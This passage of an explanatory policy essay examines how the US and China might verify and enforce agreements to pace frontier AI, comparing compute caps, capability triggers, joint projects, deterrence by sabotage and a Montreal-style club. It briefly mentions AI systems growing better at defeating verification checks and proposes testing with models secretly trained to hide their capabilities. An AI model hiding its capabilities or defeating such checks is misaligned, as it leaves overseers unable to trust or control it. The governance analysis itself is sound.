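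Protecting secrets also conflicts with checking quickly. Harack and colleagues note that governments might feel safer if verification came some time after the work, since old secrets are less valuable. But a check six months later would not detect the 90-day run until long after it had finished. Governments could perhaps use meters to raise an alarm quickly and examine the details later.

It is uncertain whether China would accept any of this. Chatham House believes that Beijing cannot allow inspections that would reveal model weights and training methods. A system that kept them hidden might avoid that objection, and some Chinese researchers are at least willing to discuss the possibilities. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers (2026) consider verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They conclude that finding arrangements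 both countries could accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

### Whether verification can be ready in time

Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, expects that a deadly AI disaster would push Trump to seek an immediate halt with Xi. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he said the United States currently lacks the technology to be confident that China had stopped. Amodo is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification made nuclear agreements possible and could do the same for AI. Amodo appears to develop verification tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

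These views conflict less than they seem to. Harris is talking about today, while Harack and colleagues, who are among the optimists, are talking about a few years from now, and their optimism depends on governments making a serious effort. Fist and colleagues similarly warn that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now.

A few years may be too long, because Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. An agreement that soon would have to use cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, suggests in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to restart.

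If he is right, a pause is easier to verify than pacing. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without knowing anything about the software inside it, but to check pacing they must distinguish permitted from forbidden work. One compromise would be to switch off half the chips in each country's declared data centres. A laboratory that had been using all its chips for training would then need twice as long for the same run. But the data centres' other customers would lose computing power too, unless companies protected them by cutting research more deeply. Hidden chips would also give a cheating state a larger advantage over a rival with half its declared chips switched off.

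Checking may get harder while governments wait for perfect tools. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for five years, a training run that now needs 32,000 chips would need only about 130. Satellites could not find so few chips, and a registry would help only if it had recorded them when they were new. Progress may slow before then, and governments may no longer be worried about today's frontier capabilities. But AI systems may also become better at defeating the checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that can resist highly capable AI, and lists mechanisms that need early research to work later. A chip registry needs less research than most of the other methods, and the longer governments go without one, the more chips inspectors would later have to find.

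## What an agreement on pace could contain and how it could hold

Inspectors can check whether a state has kept a promise to pace AI development, but governments must first agree on what the promise is, what states get for making it, and what happens to those that break it. Most proposals follow one of five designs.

| Design | Who must join | What members limit | What a member gains | How others answer a breach |
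|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | States with frontier developers | Work beyond an agreed test score | Freedom to continue until then | They resume their own work |
| Compute cap | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The size of training runs | Assurance that rivals have stopped too | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Joint project | Every state that could build frontier AI | All frontier work outside the project | A share of the results | Punishment that nobody can veto |
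| Deterrence | Nobody | Any bid for dominance | Safety from attack | Sabotage |
| Members' club | Makers of chips and models, then their customers | Whatever the members agree | Chips, models and trade | Loss of those benefits |

### Limits that start at a measured danger

Under a capability trigger, companies develop AI freely until a model passes an agreed test, such as doing most of the research needed to build its successor. They then slow down or stop until they can show that going further is safe.

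William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, suggests a short pause in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026). The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month once a panel of experts judged that AI was about to speed up technological progress enormously. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would spend the month drafting treaties. With a lead of 6.5 months, the United States would give up at most 15% of it.

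Governments might sign such a promise readily because it requires nothing of them at first. A government that thinks dangerous AI is decades away expects never to have to act on it. But when a model passes the test, the leading state may believe it is months from a decisive advantage, so the promise takes effect just when breaking it is most tempting.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also raises the technical objection that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop a dangerous ability, so people may discover the danger only after someone has trained the model. Governments would then have to control who runs that model as well as who trains the next one, which would take much more intrusive inspection.

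### Caps on computing power

A cap on compute applies before anyone knows what a model can do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, followed by talks on an agency to enforce it. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a more flexible "conditional" safety treaty. Developers could exceed a compute threshold if they submitted to audits, and an international network of safety institutes could halt their work if the risk was unacceptable. How well this worked would depend on how good the auditors were.

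The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, so new models would have to be trained with less computation than some that anyone can already download, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored data centres. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, while a hundred could reach it in about four months.

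The draft also bans some research. Better methods reduce the operations needed for a given capability by two thirds in an average year, but a single idea can reduce them much further. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut them by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid work on more capable general methods, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people are skilled enough to do the forbidden work, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Even so, governments would have to police ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips.

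This would be a moratorium, possibly for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is closer to pacing. It recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments prohibit rapid bursts of automated research, let computing power keep growing, and make companies publish how they train frontier models. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the project's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

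A reader objected in the comments on the announcement that open publication could help someone find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting communication between researchers would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the danger. The risk the reader raised grows with time, because widely published methods cannot be withdrawn if the agreement fails.

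### A joint project and the Baruch Plan

Governments could also stop racing by building frontier AI together and banning it everywhere else. The Americans proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Any such plant run by a country on its own would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

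Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls. Moscow also refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have rejected any plan, since he had ordered a crash programme a year before the talks, but this one would have required him to open his country to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs.

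*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that proposals for an AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan. The Baruch Plan was harder to accept in one respect, because the United States alone had the bomb, whereas China is only months behind in AI. AI is harder in other respects. American AI companies would have to surrender their most valuable work, whereas nobody was selling atomic energy in 1946. Scientists in a shared laboratory would also learn everything needed to build the same system at home.

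A project limited to safety research would avoid most of this. Neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Shared safety research would not slow anyone down, and companies might speed up if it made them more confident.

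### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain states that have not signed an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

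Deterrence requires no trust, and it settles who will punish a state that goes too fast. But each government has to know when its rival has gone too far, which is hard because AI advances by degrees and nobody has agreed on a limit. Sabotage may also achieve little. Suppose a training run takes three months and sabotage has a 70% chance of ruining each one. The rival would lose an average of 2.3 runs before completing one, a delay of about seven months, and would probably retaliate in the meantime.

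*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that cyberattacks would probably not be enough, and that it is hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. That could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a world of threatened sabotage would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. But states will be able to sabotage one another with or without a treaty, so any agreement would have to give them a better way to respond to suspicion.

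### A members' club and the Montreal Protocol

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members banned imports of these gases from countries that stayed out, and later banned exports to them. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs. Every country in the UN eventually joined, and members tightened the cuts until they had almost entirely stopped making CFCs.

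The protocol has also dealt with large countries that broke its rules. In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Although nobody had imposed sanctions, Beijing acted against illegal producers, and the emissions soon fell.

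An AI club could offer its members advanced chips, access to the best models and help with using them safely. Countries with no frontier developer would give up little by joining and could lose a lot if they stayed out. The United States already bars China from buying its best chips, so an offer to lift that ban in return for monitored limits might appeal to China more than a threat. But the United States would give up part of its lead. It could reduce this loss by selling chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing the chips' licences, a mechanism that Scher and colleagues also suggest.

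CFCs were much easier to give up than frontier AI will be. Chemical companies had substitutes in sight, and refrigerators still worked without CFCs. No safer product would give a government the same military or economic advantage as the most capable AI. The producers who broke the ozone rules in China were small, and Beijing had little reason to protect them, whereas a secret frontier laboratory would probably have government support.

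### What a penalty changes

A state that joins an agreement may still do better by breaking its rules. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 1.5 for racing means that racing is no longer a state's best choice.

| What the state does | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

With the penalty, pacing is better than racing whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other. Any penalty above 1 is enough in this example, because racing without a penalty is always worth 1 more than pacing.

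The penalty has to be larger if the state might escape it. If the state sees a 50% chance of being caught and punished, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter it. At 25%, the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than the whole value of winning. The penalty also has to grow with the prize. If racing alone is worth 20, even a certain penalty must exceed 17.

Both states must also face the penalty. If only China faced it, China would pace and get 0, while the United States would race and get 4. A penalty that fails to deter racing leaves both states worse off, because they each get −0.5 instead of 1 when they race and punish each other.

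Fear of a catastrophe can partly replace the threat of penalties from other states. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that expect to suffer enough from a loss of control will pause without anyone threatening them. The less dangerous a government thinks AI is, the larger the penalty other states must threaten to make it pause.

### Who could punish a great power

The Security Council cannot enforce an agreement on pace against the United States or China, because each would veto any measure against itself. Smaller states could impose sanctions, but the experience with Russia is discouraging. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of its reserves and restricted much of its trade. Russia continued the war, and its economy shrank by little more than 1% that year and grew by more than 3% the next.

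The United States and China can hurt each other more than anyone else can hurt either of them. In 2025, Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100%, and Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need. Within weeks both were negotiating a truce. Each could penalize the other, but doing so also hurt its own economy. A government that discovers a breach may therefore decide that punishing it would do too much damage at home, particularly if its rival already has the forbidden model.

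The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how difficult this is even on paper. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can order an inspection, demand that the accused give up chips or call for sanctions. But it can order an inspection only by consensus, so either power could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, though no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's proposal to abolish the veto. Scher and colleagues keep something close to a veto, which makes their draft easier for a great power to sign but harder to enforce against it.

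Under the draft, members may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities to stop a state from building superintelligence, and other members are asked not to treat this as aggression. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do, and a treaty clause would not make a strike on their data centres much less likely to start a war.

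A penalty is more believable if nobody has to decide whether to impose it. Scher and colleagues mention that each side could install switches in the other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips, or that both could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them after a breach. In the AI Futures Project's plan, computing power added after the deal would be lost if the deal ended. Governments would have to separate research chips from those that serve hospitals and banks, or a rival could use the switch as a weapon. They would also need a way to hear the accused state before anyone used the switch. Since each country would already hold the means of punishment, neither would need a Security Council vote or an army to punish a breach.

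### From shared tests to mutual limits

Neither Washington nor Beijing wants such an agreement now, and neither would give a rival the power to shut down its data centres after a few meetings. Scher and colleagues outline a process that begins with declarations, secure channels and information exchange, and adds limits only later. They present it as one possible scenario and do not recommend it over others.

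Europe went through similar stages during the Cold War. Thirty-five countries agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they extended the notice to 42 days, covered smaller exercises and allowed inspections. In 1990, NATO and the Soviet bloc agreed to limit their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. The notices and inspections had given officers on each side practice in checking what the other side reported. But Gorbachev's wish to end the Cold War probably mattered more, and the process took 15 years.

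For AI, the first stage could be shared tests. Bessent has spoken of exchanging methods for testing models, and Brookings reports general agreement at the international AI meetings of summer 2026 on the need for more independent evaluation. American and Chinese testers could begin with an open Chinese model, which both can download without learning any secrets. They should go further only when they can get nearly the same results separately and can detect deliberate cheating. To test the latter, each side could secretly train a few small models to hide what they can do, mix them with models that don't, and see whether the other side finds them.

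At the second stage, each government would give notice of large training runs, say 30 days before any run above 10²⁶ operations. The notice would give the date, the place and only a rough size, because exact figures might reveal how close the race was and provoke a sprint. Scher and colleagues would add a confidential yearly report on each country's most dangerous systems and the data centres that run them, but the report would not include weights or algorithms.

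This stage has to prove that the notices are complete. Suppose American intelligence independently finds ten large Chinese runs in a year, and China had given notice of all ten. If China had been hiding a fifth of its runs, the chance of this result would be only 11%. This calculation assumes that hidden runs are as easy to find as declared ones, when they would be harder, so officials would want other evidence as well. One confirmed omission would be a reason to stop and demand an explanation before discussing limits.

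The limit could then start at the size of the largest run either country had announced, so that neither had to give up existing work. For six months, inspectors would practise on this easy limit. Each side could stage a violation, telling only a few trusted officials on the other side, to find out how long detection takes. If detection came too late to be useful, the governments would improve the meters before lowering the limit. They would also have to show that they could settle a false alarm without ending the agreement.

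Moving in small steps limits how much a state can lose if the other cheats. If two states reach the full limit in ten equal steps and check compliance after each one, an honest state would lose, before it could respond, only about a tenth of what it would have lost had they adopted the full limit at once.

The early stages must also benefit a government that never intends to reach the last one. Shared tests help both countries keep dangerous models away from criminals, and notices prevent them from mistaking a routine project for an attempt to race ahead. If the first two stages took six months each, the limits would start after a year, by which time Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of agents may already exist. Governments could save time by starting the notices while testers were still comparing results, and by drafting the limits before they were ready to accept them.

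### What delay would cost

The most common objection to slowing AI is that it withholds medicines and economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group does not oppose growth, but that "you need to avoid the risks involved" to enjoy it. This is a good answer only if the delay reduces the risks enough to justify holding back those benefits.

Suppose more advanced AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year. A five-year delay would then lead to 25 million deaths that AI could have prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.3 percentage points. A 50-year moratorium would have to lower it by about 3 points. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is far below 0.3%, or that researchers would waste the extra years, should reject both. Someone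 who thinks the chance is 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, could accept quite a long delay.

The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution. It also leaves out the economic gains people would lose from delay. Governments can reduce the losses from delay by letting people keep using existing models and specialised medical systems, and most companies are still learning what today's AI can do for them.

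### Latecomers and outsiders

Countries that join late may see a limit as a way to keep them behind. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five states as nuclear powers and asked all others not to acquire nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory, refused to sign and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the executive council could amend the agreement, and other members could only make recommendations.

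A ceiling on training runs can help latecomers. If the leaders stop at 10²⁶ operations and a follower at 10²⁵ quadruples its largest run every year, the follower reaches the same ceiling in about 20 months. It needs enough chips to do so, so the objection is stronger against export controls than against a common ceiling. The objection is also strong against a ceiling of 10²⁴, because the leaders would keep models larger than any that a latecomer could train. A club with a grace period and guaranteed chip sales would answer much of the objection, though each exception would weaken the slowdown a little.

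States that refuse to join might catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest competitor outside the United States and China would need a couple of years to reach those two countries' present level. The two powers and their allies could lengthen that time by refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement can therefore gain time, but it cannot be relied on to prevent superintelligence forever.

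Members would eventually face the same difficulty with each other. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, another reader asked what would keep the deal in place once the United States and China both knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, since each could do so in secret. One suggested answer was that each would have to fear the technology enough to refuse to build it even if the other might not refuse. That is much harder than pacing development under inspection.

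### Concentrated power and new leaders

An agreement would give governments new powers over chips, data centres and scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian rulers could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. This argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't would be choosing between new surveillance and the ordinary power of large companies.

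The designs also differ in how much power they concentrate. A joint project would put all frontier AI in one place, and whoever took control of it would have no rival. Under a cap or a club, many companies in several countries could keep working at a similar level, and inspectors would not own the models they examine. Governments could also define the inspectors' powers narrowly, publish what the inspectors do, and make the powers expire unless legislatures renew them.

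Trump and Xi's successors will inherit any agreement the two sign, and could withdraw from it. Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. That deal was not a formal treaty, but a treaty gives limited protection too. President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. If each new American president has a 20% chance of leaving an AI agreement, the chance that it survives three of them is 51%.

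Scher and colleagues would try to deter withdrawal by requiring a state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms of past treaties, and that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. A country strong enough to matter to the agreement would probably refuse to sign such terms, or ignore them when it left.

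It may be more effective to ensure that a country gains little by leaving. If the other members could resume full speed within weeks, a president who left would gain only a short head start and would lose access to their chips and trade. Pressure from companies would also matter. American chemical manufacturers that had invested in substitutes for CFCs had little reason to want CFCs back, so they put little pressure on presidents to leave the Montreal Protocol. AI companies would be harder to satisfy, because a more capable model would still be worth a fortune to whichever company built it first.
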